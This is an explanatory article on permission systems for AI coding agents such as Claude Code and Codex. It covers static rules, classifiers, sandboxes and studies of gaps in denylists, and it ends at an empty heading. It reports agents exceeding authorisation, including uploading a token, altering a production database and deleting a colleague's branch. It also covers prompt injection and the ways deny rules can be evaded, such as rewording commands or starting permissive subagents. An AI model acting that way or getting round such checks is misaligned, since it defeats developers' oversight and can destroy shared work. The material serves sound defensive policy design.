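# Permission classifiers and static permission rules for AI coding agents

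## What a permission system for a coding agent has to decide

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by proposing actions in a loop. A developer types a request, such as "fix the failing login test", and the model proposes an action, known as a tool call, to read a file, run a test or change some lines of code. The program around the model, called the harness, receives the tool call, carries it out and returns the result. The model then proposes the next action, and the loop continues until the task is finished or someone stops it. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known coding agents.

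The model by itself only produces text. The harness runs the tool calls that delete files or send web requests, often with the developer's own credentials. The harness is therefore the natural place for a check, and its permission system decides whether to run a call, refuse it, or send it to a reviewer first.

There are two main ways to build a permission system. A static policy is a set of rules, written before the session, that determines which calls may run regardless of the conversation. A permission classifier is a second model that reads each proposed action with some of its context and allows or blocks it just before it would run. Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review use classifiers, usually in addition to some fixed rules.

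### The path of a tool call

*One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) describes an arrangement that Claude Code, Codex and the open-source agent OpenCode broadly share. A deny list holds patterns for commands that must never run, and an allow list holds patterns for those that may run without further checks. The deny list takes precedence if a command matches both. Commands that match neither list go to an evaluator, usually the user, though some newer designs use a model.

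Claude Code has more stages. Suppose the model proposes `git push origin --delete feature/login`, a command that removes a branch (a separate line of work in a code repository) from the server that a team shares. Anthropic's documentation for developers gives six steps:

1. The harness runs any hooks, which are scripts that the developer or the organisation has attached to tool calls. A hook can refuse the call. A hook that approves it does not switch off the next two steps.
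2. If the call matches a deny rule, for instance one for every command that begins with `git push`, the harness refuses it. This holds even in bypass mode, the setting that otherwise runs tool calls without approval.
3. If the call matches an ask rule, it goes to a reviewer, again even in bypass mode.
4. The harness applies the session's permission mode. Bypass mode approves nearly everything that gets this far. A mode for accepting edits approves file changes inside the working directory, which does not help a push to a server.
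5. If the call matches an allow rule, it runs. Some calls need no rule, such as reading a file in the working directory.
6. Whatever remains goes to a reviewer: a prompt on the screen, or a function that the builder of an automated system has supplied. One mode, called "don't ask", turns this last step into a refusal.

Auto mode puts its classifier near the end of this path. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, read-only tool calls, calls that match narrow allow rules, and edits inside the project go through without the classifier, which decides whether to allow all other calls. When it blocks a call, the model receives the refusal as the call's result and can look for a safer way to do the task.

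All this happens in the harness. A developer can put "never push to the main branch" in the prompt or in the project's file of standing instructions, but Anthropic warns that such text affects what the model attempts, not what the harness permits. Deny rules also have a gap, because a mod (an extension that the developer installs) can approve a call that a deny rule refuses, unless the machine has administrator-managed settings or the session uses a Team or Enterprise login.

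The weak point of the older design is the human reviewer. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, point out that a single request to restructure a login module can produce dozens of prompts. People who face that many begin to approve them without reading, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of prompts, and Chen and Lin infer that the ask list has largely turned into a second allow list. The percentage alone does not establish this, because attentive reviewers would also accept most prompts if most of the calls were harmless. Still, concern about approval fatigue explains why vendors have replaced the reviewer with a model. A model does not tire, but it can hallucinate, as Chen and Lin note, and hostile text can mislead it.

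### Verdicts fixed beforehand and verdicts that depend on the session

Static rules and classifiers both act after the model proposes a call and before the harness runs it. A static policy returns allow, ask or deny based only on the call, while a classifier can also use what the user asked for and what the agent has done so far.

Whether the branch deletion in the earlier example is right depends on what the developer asked for. Suppose the developer writes "feature/login is merged, delete this branch here and on the server." Deleting the branch is then right. In another session the developer writes "clean up old branches", and the agent lists the branches on the server, picks those whose names fit a pattern and proposes to delete them. The command for `feature/login` can be identical to the one in the first session, but now it may destroy a colleague's work, and the developer may have meant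 only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic took this second case from its internal incident log and gives it as an example of what auto mode should block, since the request was vague and the deletion irreversible.

No static rule can give the right verdict in both sessions. An allow rule would wrongly permit the second deletion, and a deny rule would wrongly block the first. An ask rule avoids both errors by leaving the decision to a reviewer who knows the context. A static policy with ask rules therefore already relies on contextual judgment, and choosing a permission system is partly a choice of who or what supplies that judgment.

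Wang and colleagues give two reasons why fixed rules cannot cover every permission decision. First, an agent forms new sub-goals as it works, so nobody can list in advance every permission a task will need. Second, some decisions depend on what an action means in context, which a pattern that matches command names cannot capture. For example, whether it is safe to delete all the temporary files in a project depends on how that project uses them.

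The same paper nevertheless argues for relying on rules and people rather than model judges. A rule that permits reading inside the project folder gives the same answer every time, and software can check it immediately. A model that has to decide whether reading the system's list of user accounts is "relevant" to fixing a web application must guess what the user intended, perhaps from a request that says no more than "fix this bug". An attacker who can manipulate the agent with planted text may also be able to manipulate the judge. These objections are serious, but the paper also claims that none of the 21 production systems it surveyed as of April 2026 uses a model to check actions against the user's intent. That is hard to reconcile with auto mode, whose classifier reads the user's messages for that purpose.

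A developer can turn a judgement about one task into a fixed verdict while using the agent. Claude Code's prompts often offer the answer "Yes, and don't ask again". Anthropic explains that choosing this for a shell command saves an allow rule that applies to future sessions in the same repository. The rule then covers tasks that nobody had thought of when the developer approved the command.

### Roles, and how far the term fits

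Fixed permissions have a long history outside AI, and much of their vocabulary comes from role-based access control. In *Role-Based Access Controls*, Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argued against the assumption that users should grant access to files at their own discretion. They argued that in a hospital or a bank, the organisation owns the information, so people's permissions should depend on their job. For example, a doctor may prescribe medicine but cannot pass that power to a nurse, and a pharmacist may dispense medicine but not prescribe it.

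Their model ties subjects (users or the programs acting for them) to roles, and roles to transactions (operations on particular data). It has three rules: a subject must have an active role before executing any transaction, the subject must be authorised for that role, and the role must permit the transaction. The third rule is written exec(s, t) ⇒ t ∈ TA(AR(s)), where AR(s) is the active role of subject s and TA(r) is the set of transactions that role r permits. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, so another check may still refuse a transaction that the role permits.

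Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, turned this into a family of models with four basic sets: users, roles, permissions and sessions. A user can hold many roles, and a role can have many permissions. In a session, the user activates some of those roles and gets all their permissions combined. This supports least privilege, the principle that a user should have no more power than the job requires, because someone with a powerful role can leave it inactive until a task needs it. Sandhu and colleagues note that a "user" could also be an autonomous agent, though they wrote with people in mind. According to NIST, a later version of the model became an American industry standard in 2004.

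Today's coding agents borrow from this scheme but implement little of it. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 16 of the 21 systems let users configure boundaries such as permitted directories, 15 ask for approval at run time and 14 accept policy rules. The survey has no separate category for roles. A permission mode is a little like a role because it groups permissions under a name, but it belongs to a session, and in Claude Code the developer can usually change it with a keystroke. The organisation defines roles in the 1992 sense. Claude Code's nearest equivalent to that central authority is managed settings, which let an administrator impose rules that a developer's own settings cannot override. A subagent, a helper that the main agent starts for part of a task, can have its own permission mode, but it inherits the main session's mode when that session runs in auto or bypass mode, so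 its permissions are less fixed than a role's.

Even a full role system would leave gaps. Sandhu and colleagues placed the control of sequences of operations outside their model, but much of the danger with coding agents comes from sequences. Reading a file of passwords may be harmless, and so may a web request, unless the request sends the file's contents. Ferraiolo and Kuhn describe a version of this problem in payments. A static rule says that nobody who can initiate payments may also authorise them. Their more flexible, dynamic rule lets one person do both, except for the same payment, and the system can only check that during operation. That check still applies a fixed condition to recorded facts, whereas a permission classifier has to interpret what somebody meant, which is less clear-cut.

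### Why an agent takes a dangerous action

Anthropic distinguishes four causes, and they put different demands on a permission system.

The first is overeager behaviour, in which the agent serves the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorised. In the company's incident log, one agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to alter the structure of a production database. Such actions are hard to spot because they look like ordinary problem-solving. Detecting them depends mostly on comparing what the agent did with what the user requested.

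An agent makes an honest mistake when it acts on a false belief, such as that a shared resource is a test copy or that someone else's branch is its own. In the branch case, the user's words may not be enough to decide whether to allow the action, because the missing fact is who owns the branch.

In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page, a file or a tool's output, and the agent follows them instead of doing the user's task. Chen and Lin test deny lists against a severe version of this threat, in which the attacker knows all the rules and can dictate the agent's commands. A rule list that is adequate against an agent's mistakes may fail badly against such an attacker, so a test result means little unless the reader knows which of the two the test assumed.

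The last cause is a misaligned model that pursues a goal of its own. When Sonnet 4.6 ran the classifier, Anthropic wrote that it was not seeing this in practice and that it had tuned auto mode for overeager behaviour and honest mistakes. The immediate remedy for all four causes is to block the call.

### Permission and containment

A permission system decides whether the harness may attempt an action, while containment limits what the resulting process can reach. The usual tool for containment is a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces on access to files and network addresses.

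A small example shows why both are needed. A developer denies the agent access to `.env`, a file that often holds passwords, and allows `npm test`, which runs the project's tests. One of the tests is a script that opens `.env`. The harness runs it anyway, because `npm test` is allowed. Anthropic says its file rules do not cover programs that open files themselves, and refers readers to the sandbox, which can block any process inside it from reading the file.

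Codex has a separate setting for each of the two layers. OpenAI calls them the sandbox mode, which limits what commands can technically do, and the approval policy, which sets when the agent must stop and ask. In the standard local setup, Codex works freely inside the sandbox and needs approval to go beyond it, so the sandbox's limits determine how often it has to ask. In an illustrative snapshot from OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. Full Access removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts. Anthropic advises running Claude Code's bypass mode in a container or virtual machine, which then provides the containment.

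A sandbox cannot resolve the branch case, because the command succeeds in both sessions if the sandbox lets the agent reach the team's server with credentials that permit deletion. Claude Code's sandbox also covers only shell commands and the processes they start, so the permission rules have to cover calls to outside services through other tools.

### Misses and false blocks

A permission system can go wrong in two directions. With dangerous and harmless calls in the rows and the system's verdict in the columns, there are four outcomes:

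| | The system lets the call run | The system blocks the call |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous call | Miss | Correct block |
| Harmless call | Correct pass | False block |

The miss rate is the share of dangerous calls that the system lets through (misses divided by the total of the first row). The false-block rate is the share of harmless calls that it blocks (false blocks divided by the total of the second row). Anthropic uses the statistical names, false-negative rate and false-positive rate. A system can easily bring the miss rate to zero by blocking every call, or the false-block rate to zero by approving every call.

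The miss rate is a share of dangerous calls and the false-block rate is a share of harmless ones, so most blocks can be mistaken even when the false-block rate is low. In an invented example, an agent makes 10,000 harmless calls and 50 dangerous ones, and the system has a miss rate of 10% and a false-block rate of 1%. It blocks 45 dangerous calls and 100 harmless ones, so fewer than a third of its blocks are justified.

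Sorting calls into the two rows takes judgement as well. Deleting `feature/login` belongs in the second row if the developer asked for it by name, and in the first if the agent inferred it from "clean up old branches". Whoever labels the test cases therefore needs to see the conversation as well as the command, even when scoring a static policy that ignores the conversation. Calls that match an ask rule can't be assigned to a column until a reviewer answers, and if the reviewer approves every prompt, each dangerous call among them counts as a miss.

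## Writing a static policy with roles, rules and a sandbox

The author of a static policy starts from the work the agent has to do, and proceeds in this order:

1. List the actions the work needs.
2. Sort them by how easily someone can undo them and how far their effects reach.
3. Group them into roles.
4. Write allow, ask and deny rules for each role.
5. Set the sandbox.
6. Limit each role's credentials.
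7. Lock the settings centrally, so that nobody can loosen them during a session.

### From actions to roles

A team that maintains a JavaScript web service might need its agents to read and edit the code, run the tests, install the project's declared packages, push branches to the team's Git server, and deploy. A list of these tasks made from memory usually misses something, and a log of a few ordinary sessions helps to complete it. Prempti, an experimental tool from the Falco security project, can produce such a log for Claude Code. It intercepts each tool call before the harness runs it and checks the call against rules. In monitor mode it only records the results. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Falco, recommends starting in this mode. In guardrails mode the same rules return allow, ask or deny. The default rules deny access to `~/.ssh/`, for example, and block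 commands that pipe downloaded content straight into a shell.

Prempti's makers say its main limit is that it monitors the calls the agent declares, not what the resulting programs do. If an agent compiles a malicious program and runs it, the log shows `gcc main.c -o main` and `./main`, but nothing that `./main` did afterwards. They describe Prempti as a complement to a sandbox, not a replacement. A list built from such a log therefore needs additional entries for whatever the tests and build scripts do by themselves.

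The second step gives each action a provisional verdict.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Reach | Starting verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read source code | Nothing to undo | Project folder | Allow |
| Edit a source file | Yes, if Git holds the earlier version | Project folder | Allow |
| Delete a file that Git does not track | No | Project folder | Ask |
| Run tests | Usually | Whatever the test code can reach | Allow inside a sandbox |
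| Install declared packages | Usually | The machine, since packages can run code | Allow inside a sandbox |
| Push a branch | Mostly | The whole team | Ask |
| Deploy | Only in part | The service's users | Reserve for one role |

Roles should then separate actions that are dangerous in combination. Ferraiolo and Kuhn's rule that nobody who can initiate payments may also authorise them applies directly to coding agents, so the agent that writes code should not be the one that deploys it.

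Claude Code has no role setting, so a team has to build a role from a separate session with its own rules, permission mode, sandbox and credentials. Subagents are a weaker way to build one because they can inherit the main session's mode. Anthropic lists `acceptEdits` among the inherited modes, so a subagent that relies only on its mode to stay read-only could edit files if the main session is in `acceptEdits` mode.

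### How Claude Code evaluates rules

A Claude Code rule names a tool and, usually, a pattern in parentheses. Bash is the tool that runs shell commands.

| Rule | What it matches |
|---|---|
| `Bash(npm run build)` | That exact command |
| `Bash(git log *)` | `git log` with any arguments, or none |
| `Read(.env)` | Files of that name in the current directory or below it |
| `WebFetch(domain:example.com)` | Web requests to that host, but not to its subdomains |
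| `mcp__github__get_*` | Tools whose names begin with `get_` on a server configured as `github` |

The last form covers tools that reach the agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside services.

Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. According to Anthropic, a more specific rule gets no priority. If an administrator denies `Bash(aws *)`, a developer cannot make an exception by allowing `Bash(aws s3 ls)`. An ask rule overrides a narrower allow rule in the same way. To deny all but certain commands, a policy author must therefore write a deny pattern that doesn't match those commands.

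A deny rule for a whole tool, such as `Bash` with no pattern, removes the tool from the model's context. A deny rule with a pattern leaves the tool in context but blocks matching calls.

When a call is ambiguous, the matching is stricter for allow rules than for deny rules:

| Situation | An allow rule is enough if | A deny rule applies if |
|---|---|---|
| Several commands joined, as in `npm test && rm notes.txt` | Every part has approval | Any part matches |
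| A variable set before the command, as in `FOO=bar rm notes.txt` | The variable is on a built-in safe list | The command matches, whatever the variable |
| A file reached through a symbolic link | Both the link and its target match | Either one matches |
| A folder pattern such as `secrets/**` | The folder is directly under the current directory | A folder of that name lies at any depth below it |

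Claude Code also checks the file to which a shell command redirects its output, so permission to run `git commit` does not extend to `git commit > /some/other/file`.

A rule can look right but fail to protect the intended files. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* warns that an absolute path needs two leading slashes, not one. In a developer's personal settings, `Read(/secrets/**)` therefore protects a folder inside `~/.claude`, not the secrets in any project. A path rule for the Write tool, such as `Write(docs/**)`, never matches, because Claude Code checks all file changes against Edit rules. Rules for shell commands have a broader weakness, because they match the text of a command and an agent can often write the command differently and get the same result.

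### Permission modes

The permission mode settles calls that no deny or ask rule has caught. The table adapts one in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

| Mode | What runs without a prompt |
|---|---|
| Manual (`default` in settings files) | Reads |
| `acceptEdits` | Reads, file edits and common file commands inside the working directory |
| `plan` | Reads and, where auto mode is available, shell commands that the classifier approves |
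| `auto` | Whatever the rules or the classifier approve |
| `dontAsk` | Reads and calls that an allow rule approves; Claude Code refuses the rest |
| `bypassPermissions` | Nearly everything |

In `acceptEdits` mode, an agent can run common file commands in the project without asking. These include `rm`, so the agent can delete untracked work. An ask rule for `Bash(rm *)` restores the prompt, because Claude Code checks ask rules before the mode. Edits to some folders that hold repository state or the agent's own configuration, such as `.git` and `.claude`, still prompt, even if a settings file has an allow rule for them.

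Anyone who wants a purely static policy now has to switch the classifier off, because auto mode has been the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan since Claude Code version 2.1.283. From version 2.1.302, unattended command-line runs started with `claude -p` begin in Manual mode unless someone sets another, and Claude Code denies any call that needs approval if nothing is available to approve it. A project's settings file cannot start a session in auto or bypass mode, so a downloaded repository cannot loosen the mode that way.

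### The sandbox in Claude Code

Claude Code combines its sandbox settings and permission rules to set the sandbox's limits, so a `Read(.env)` deny rule also stops a sandboxed test script from opening `.env`. Sandboxed commands have no network access by default. The administrator lists the hosts they may reach, and an allow rule such as `WebFetch(domain:example.com)` also adds its host to that list. A plain `WebFetch` allow rule lets the agent fetch any page but adds no hosts to the sandbox's list.

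Two sandbox defaults favour convenience. With `autoAllowBashIfSandboxed` on, as it is by default, sandboxed commands generally run without a prompt, even if an ask rule covers the whole Bash tool. Ask rules that name a command, such as `Bash(git push *)`, still prompt. This setting suits a team that trusts the sandbox more than its list of commands, but a team that would rather rely on the list needs to turn it off. By default, the agent can also retry a command outside the sandbox, and an allow rule can approve that retry without a prompt. Strict sandbox mode removes the retry.

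Even a strict sandbox permits damage inside its limits. Anthropic notes that a sandboxed command can still delete the working directory.

### The same controls in Codex

Codex runs the agent in a sandbox and asks for approval only when an action would go outside it. In `workspace-write` mode, the agent can edit the project and run commands there, while `read-only` mode is for an agent that should only inspect. The `writable_roots` setting adds folders that the agent may change. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists what needs approval: commands that request wider sandbox permissions, blocked network requests, edits outside the writable folders, and some calls to outside tools.

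The approval policy determines what happens when the agent reaches the sandbox's limits. With `on-request`, the agent can ask to go beyond them, and a person or the Auto-review agent decides. A granular policy keeps only some categories of approval prompt. With `never`, the agent makes no requests, and the sandbox's limits still apply.

Codex rules match the first words of a command. For example, `["cargo", "test"]` matches the command that runs a Rust project's tests, and `["pnpm", "run", "lint"]` matches one named script. OpenAI recommends narrow prefixes like these for routine commands that would otherwise need review, and warns against broad ones like `["python"]` or `["curl"]`. A rule for `["python"]` would allow any Python program, which would remove most of the boundary's protection.

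The two products therefore require different numbers of rules. Codex needs no rule for running tests or editing source, because both stay inside the sandbox. If the sandbox blocks the network, installing a package and pushing a branch both appear as blocked network requests, and only a prefix rule or a reviewer can treat them differently. In Claude Code, when automatic approval of sandboxed commands is off, the author needs an allow rule for each command that should run without a prompt. The exceptions are built-in read-only commands, such as `ls` and `grep`, and any commands the permission mode approves.

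### Credentials and central settings

If the token stored on a developer's machine allows deleting any branch or deploying to production, only the rules on command text stop the agent from doing either. A narrower token adds a second limit, which the server enforces however the command is worded. The implementer's token should allow only pushing branches, and the Git server should protect the main branch. Only the release machine should hold the deployment token.

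The remaining task is to stop people from loosening the policy. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) separates written instructions, which are advisory, from three enforced layers: permission rules, the sandbox and operating-system isolation. It describes managed policy as the only control a user cannot unset. That holds for users without administrator rights on their machine, but Anthropic points out that a local administrator can edit the managed source. Managed settings also apply only to Claude Code, so a developer can still call the same model from another tool.

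For a static policy, four managed settings matter most:

- `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` makes Claude Code ignore permission rules from personal and project files and from the command line. Rules that developers saved with "don't ask again" lose their effect, but so do their own deny rules, so the administrator has to copy any useful ones into the managed file.
- `disableBypassPermissionsMode` and `disableAutoMode` remove those two modes.
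- `allowManagedDomainsOnly` limits the sandbox's network list to hosts that an administrator chose.

An organisation can deliver these settings from Anthropic's web console, through device-management software, or as a file on each machine. By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source that contains any policy setting and skips most of what the others contain, without warning. For example, if the platform team keeps its deny rules in a file on each machine and someone later sets a default model in the web console, the deny rules stop applying because the console ranks higher. The `/status` command shows which source is in force and which ones Claude Code skipped. Since version 2.1.242, administrators can have Claude Code merge the sources instead.

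Claude Code handles most errors in a managed file safely. It refuses to start if the file is not valid JSON, and if it cannot read the list of deny rules, it does not apply the allow rules either. However, if Claude Code lacks operating system permission to open the file and no other administrator source supplies a policy, the session starts without a policy.

### Three agents and five tool calls

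The JavaScript team sets up three agents. The reviewer reads proposed changes and reports problems. The implementer works on a developer's machine, with the developer present. The release agent runs on a dedicated server, and only after a person has approved the release. Each machine has its own managed settings file, which is how Anthropic suggests giving different groups different policies.

| | Reviewer | Implementer | Release agent |
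|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | `dontAsk` | `acceptEdits` | `dontAsk` |
| Allow | None needed | `Bash(npm test *)`, `Bash(npm ci)`, `Bash(git add *)`, `Bash(git commit *)` | `Bash(npm test)`, `Bash(npm ci)`, `Bash(/opt/release/deploy production)` |
| Ask | None | `Bash(git push *)`, `Bash(rm *)` | None |
| Deny | `Bash`, `Edit`, `Write`, `NotebookEdit`, `Agent`, `mcp__*`, `Read(.env)` | `Bash(/opt/release/*)`, `mcp__*`, `Read(.env)` | `Edit`, `Write`, `NotebookEdit`, `Agent`, `mcp__*`, `Read(.env)` |
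| Network for shell commands | No shell | Package registry, Git server | Package registry, deployment server |
| Credentials | None | Token that can push branches | Deployment token |

The reviewer has no shell, so the job that starts the reviewer saves the proposed changes to a file for it to read. The policy bans `Agent`, the tool that starts subagents, because calls to it need no approval and a subagent started from a `dontAsk` session can run in its own, more permissive mode. The deployment script is in `/opt/release`, outside the project, so the implementer cannot change what the script does by editing the repository.

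The implementer's file follows the shape of the sample in Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "defaultMode": "acceptEdits",
    "allow": ["Bash(npm test *)", "Bash(npm ci)",
              "Bash(git add *)", "Bash(git commit *)"],
    "ask": ["Bash(git push *)", "Bash(rm *)"],
    "deny": ["Bash(/opt/release/*)", "mcp__*", "Read(.env)"],
    "disableAutoMode": "disable",
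    "disableBypassPermissionsMode": "disable"
  },
  "allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly": true,
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "autoAllowBashIfSandboxed": false,
    "network": {
      "allowedDomains": ["registry.npmjs.org", "git.example.com"],
      "allowManagedDomainsOnly": true
    }
  }
}
```

Five calls then get these verdicts:

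| Tool call | Reviewer | Implementer | Release agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run tests: `npm test` | Tool absent | Runs | Runs |
| Edit `src/login.js` | Tool absent | Runs | Tool absent |
| Install declared packages: `npm ci` | Tool absent | Runs | Runs |
| Push: `git push origin feature/login` | Tool absent | Developer decides | Refused |
| Deploy: `/opt/release/deploy production` | Tool absent | Refused | Runs |

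**Running the tests.** When the implementer proposes `npm test`, no deny or ask rule matches, and `acceptEdits` does not cover it. The allow rule matches, so the command runs inside the sandbox. The implementer may add arguments, for instance to run one test file, but the release agent may run `npm test` only without arguments because its rule has no asterisk.

The implementer can edit source files without an allow rule because its permission mode approves changes inside the project. That mode also lets it edit `package.json`, which defines what `npm test` runs. The safety of an allow rule for `npm test` therefore depends on the sandbox the tests run in.

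`npm ci` installs the versions in the project's lock file, and the sandbox lets it reach the package registry. No rule covers adding a new package with `npm install`, so the implementer's developer is asked to approve it, and the release agent is refused.

**Pushing a branch.** When the implementer tries to push, the ask rule requires the developer's approval. The team cannot exempt feature branches by allowing `Bash(git push origin feature/*)`, because the ask rule overrides the allow rule. No rule for the release agent covers pushing, so its push has no approval and `dontAsk` refuses it.

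A deny rule blocks the implementer from deploying. If a differently worded command gets past the rule, the implementer still can't deploy because it has neither the script nor the token. The release agent may run one exact command. Its permission mode never prompts for approval, so a person has to approve the release beforehand.

### The case for fixed verdicts

A static policy returns the same verdict every time for the same call, rules, mode and harness version. A team can therefore save the five calls above as a test and expect the results in the table to stay the same. The test is worth repeating after each update, because Anthropic adjusts how rules are matched. Before version 2.1.268, for example, a deny rule written through a linked folder did not apply to files that the agent named by their real location.

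Matching a rule also needs no model, so it uses no tokens and still works when a classifier is unavailable. By contrast, Anthropic's classifier reads part of the transcript with each action it reviews, which adds a round trip before the action runs.

People can also read the policy before any agent runs under it. A team can keep it in version control, discuss changes to it and show an auditor the rule that forbids deployment. Claude Code's `/permissions` command lists each rule with the file it came from. The auditor still has to check the mode, the sandbox and the managed sources, because the rules alone do not determine what the agent can do.

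The strongest argument for static rules is that persuading the agent doesn't change them. Text planted in a web page may convince the implementer that it must deploy at once, but the deny rule for `/opt/release` still applies. A limit stated in conversation is less durable, even without an attacker. If a user tells Claude Code in auto mode not to push, the classifier looks for that message in the transcript at each check, so the limit can be lost when the harness shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule to anyone who needs a hard guarantee.

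That protection covers only the rule's own verdict. An ask rule passes the decision to a person, and a plausible explanation can mislead that person. The policy also stays the same when the task changes, unless someone writes or generates a new one for each task.

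## Checking a static policy for gaps

A static policy gives the same verdict on the same call every time, so any mistake in it repeats. Three problems need separate checks. A deny rule may miss commands that have the effect its author wanted to prevent. Allow rules tend to grow until they cover almost anything. A rule that matches exactly the calls its author had in mind can still approve one that nobody authorised.

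### Deny rules that miss the effect

Because shell rules match text, an agent can often get past a deny rule by wording the command differently. Anthropic says in its documentation that a deny rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

Allow rules also match text, but they fail more safely than deny rules. If the agent words a command in an unexpected way, an allow rule that fails to match causes an unnecessary prompt or refusal, whereas a deny rule that fails to match leaves a forbidden command to a later check, which may approve it.

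Chen and Lin measured how common this gap is. They collected 1,709 denylists, with 13,332 rules in total, from GitHub repositories: 1,000 for Claude Code, 573 for OpenCode and 136 for Codex. They then looked at seven operations on files: reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing permissions and changing the owner. By their definition, a list blocks an operation incompletely if it denies at least one command that performs the operation but not all of them. For each operation they calculated:

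share of incomplete lists = lists that block it incompletely ÷ lists that block it at all

To find the missing commands, they gave a language model the documentation for each command on a standard Debian Linux system and asked which of the seven operations the command could perform. A program then ran each suggestion in a sandbox. To test for reading, for instance, it put a unique string in a file and checked whether the string appeared in the command's output. When a suggestion failed, the model received the error and could try again, up to five times. These tests kept wrong guesses from being counted as gaps, but the model may have missed real gaps, so the results are a lower bound. The run took three hours and cost $25 in model use, which an attacker could easily afford.

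The share of incomplete lists ranged from 69.0% to 98.6% across the seven operations. A list is incomplete for an operation if it blocks the operation at all but misses at least one command for it. Lists that ignore an operation altogether are excluded from that operation's figure.

These percentages depend on what each list was meant to block, which Chen and Lin infer from the list itself. They assume that anyone who denies `rm` wants to block every kind of deletion. That person may only have wanted to catch accidental deletions made with the agent's usual command, and the rule may do that well. Chen and Lin show that most lists would fail against an attacker who can choose the command, but they do not show how often an agent gets past a list by accident. They also leave out network operations, including sending data to an outside server.

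Completing a list by hand is rarely practical. The table shows how many commands an author would have to add to block each operation fully on the test system.

| Operation | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 217 | 200–222 |
| Create a file | 98 | 63–180 |
| Write to a file | 97 | 5–106 |
| Delete a file | 54 | 38–58 |
| Copy a file | 39 | 27–40 |
| Change a file's owner | 11 | 7–12 |
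| Change a file's permissions | 3 | 1–13 |

The often-quoted figure of 217 applies only to reading. Closing every gap in the operations a list already blocks would take 180 additions on average and up to 603. The paper's analysis of causes covers only 144 commands, so these totals may count several uses of one program separately.

Chen and Lin report that their statistics confirm two causes of the gaps. One is that list writers don't know about some commands. Less widely installed commands were more likely to be missing from the lists, although popularity made almost no difference for commands that delete. The other is that list writers leave out multi-purpose commands because their agents need them for harmless work. Commands that can perform several of the operations were missing from a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands that perform only one. That evidence is weaker than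 it looks, because a command with several uses could be missing from more lists whether or not anyone left it out deliberately. Chen and Lin rejected a third explanation, that the missing commands' capabilities are hard to discover, because most of the gaps involved commands whose short documentation mentions the operation.

Lists maintained by experts can have gaps too. Claude Code has a built-in list of commands that can run arbitrary code, and in auto mode, users' allow rules can't approve the commands on it. Chen and Lin found that the list was missing a standard Unix tool and reported the gap to Anthropic.

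A reviewer can look for gaps in a denylist by writing down the effect each deny rule should prevent, then checking whether a second control prevents that effect however the agent words the command. This works better than reading through the denylist, which will not reveal what it lacks. If there is no second control, the deny rule only guards against accidents.

Automated tests help with a narrower problem. OpenAI's *Rules* explains that a Codex rule can include examples of commands that it should and should not match, which Codex checks when it loads the file:

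```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["git", "push"],
    decision = "prompt",
    match = ["git push origin feature/login"],
    not_match = ["git status"],
)
```

These examples catch typing errors and misunderstandings of the syntax, but only for commands the author thought of. Codex splits only simple scripts into separate commands. If a script contains a loop or a variable, Codex matches its rules against the whole script, so a rule that forbids one command inside it does not apply.

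### Allow rules that grow too broad

Users often create an allow rule to stop a repeated prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created an allow rule for the shell. It also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters, such as `Bash(python:*)`. The interpreter rules allow nearly as much, because an interpreter runs whatever program it receives and the agent can write that program.

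The 5% and 43% are percentages of an unclear base. If the base is all active users, almost everyone who wrote a shell rule wrote a very broad one. If it is only those who wrote a rule, about 24% of active users have a very broad one. Broad rules are common either way, and Anthropic says the share is growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

A quarter of interactive sessions also started in bypass mode, which skips the rules altogether. Some of those may have run in a container, as Anthropic recommends, so the figure does not measure how many were unprotected. Anthropic published these numbers to support making auto mode the default, and it had an interest in showing that hand-written rules work badly.

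OpenAI found a similar pattern among its own staff. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that "a sizable minority" of internal users had allowed every command that begins with `python`. One configuration file always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts another Codex session without approvals or a sandbox. They attribute these permissive rules to frustration with approval prompts, many of which concern ordinary network calls or simple scripts, and say the same frustration leads users to turn on Full Access mode.

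Approval prompts make it easy to add rules. When a user approves a chain of commands in Claude Code with "don't ask again", Claude Code can save up to five rules at once. Codex may suggest a prefix rule when it asks for approval, and OpenAI advises users to read the suggestion carefully before accepting it. A reviewer should therefore check the saved rules as well as those the team wrote deliberately. Claude Code usually stores rules saved from prompts in `.claude/settings.local.json`, and Codex stores them in `~/.codex/rules/default.rules`.

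Some broad rules are easy to recognise by their shape:

| Allow rule in Claude Code | What it covers |
|---|---|
| `Bash` or `Bash(*)` | Every shell command |
| `Bash(python *)` or `Bash(node *)` | Any program the agent can write in that language |
| `Bash(devbox run *)` | Any command that follows `run` |
| `Bash(git * main)` | Any Git subcommand, with any options before it, if the command ends in `main` |

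Other broad rules look narrow. For example, one rule lets the JavaScript team's implementer run `npm test`, but the implementer can change what that command runs. If an agent can change what a permitted command runs, the rule allowing it is about as broad as one allowing an interpreter.

Auto mode suspends the broadest allow rules while it is on. Under a purely static policy, an administrator can make Claude Code ignore all rules outside the managed file, as the JavaScript team did. This stops the drift in Claude Code, but the permission prompts return, so the managed file needs narrow allow rules for the routine commands that trigger them.

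### Correct rules and unauthorised calls

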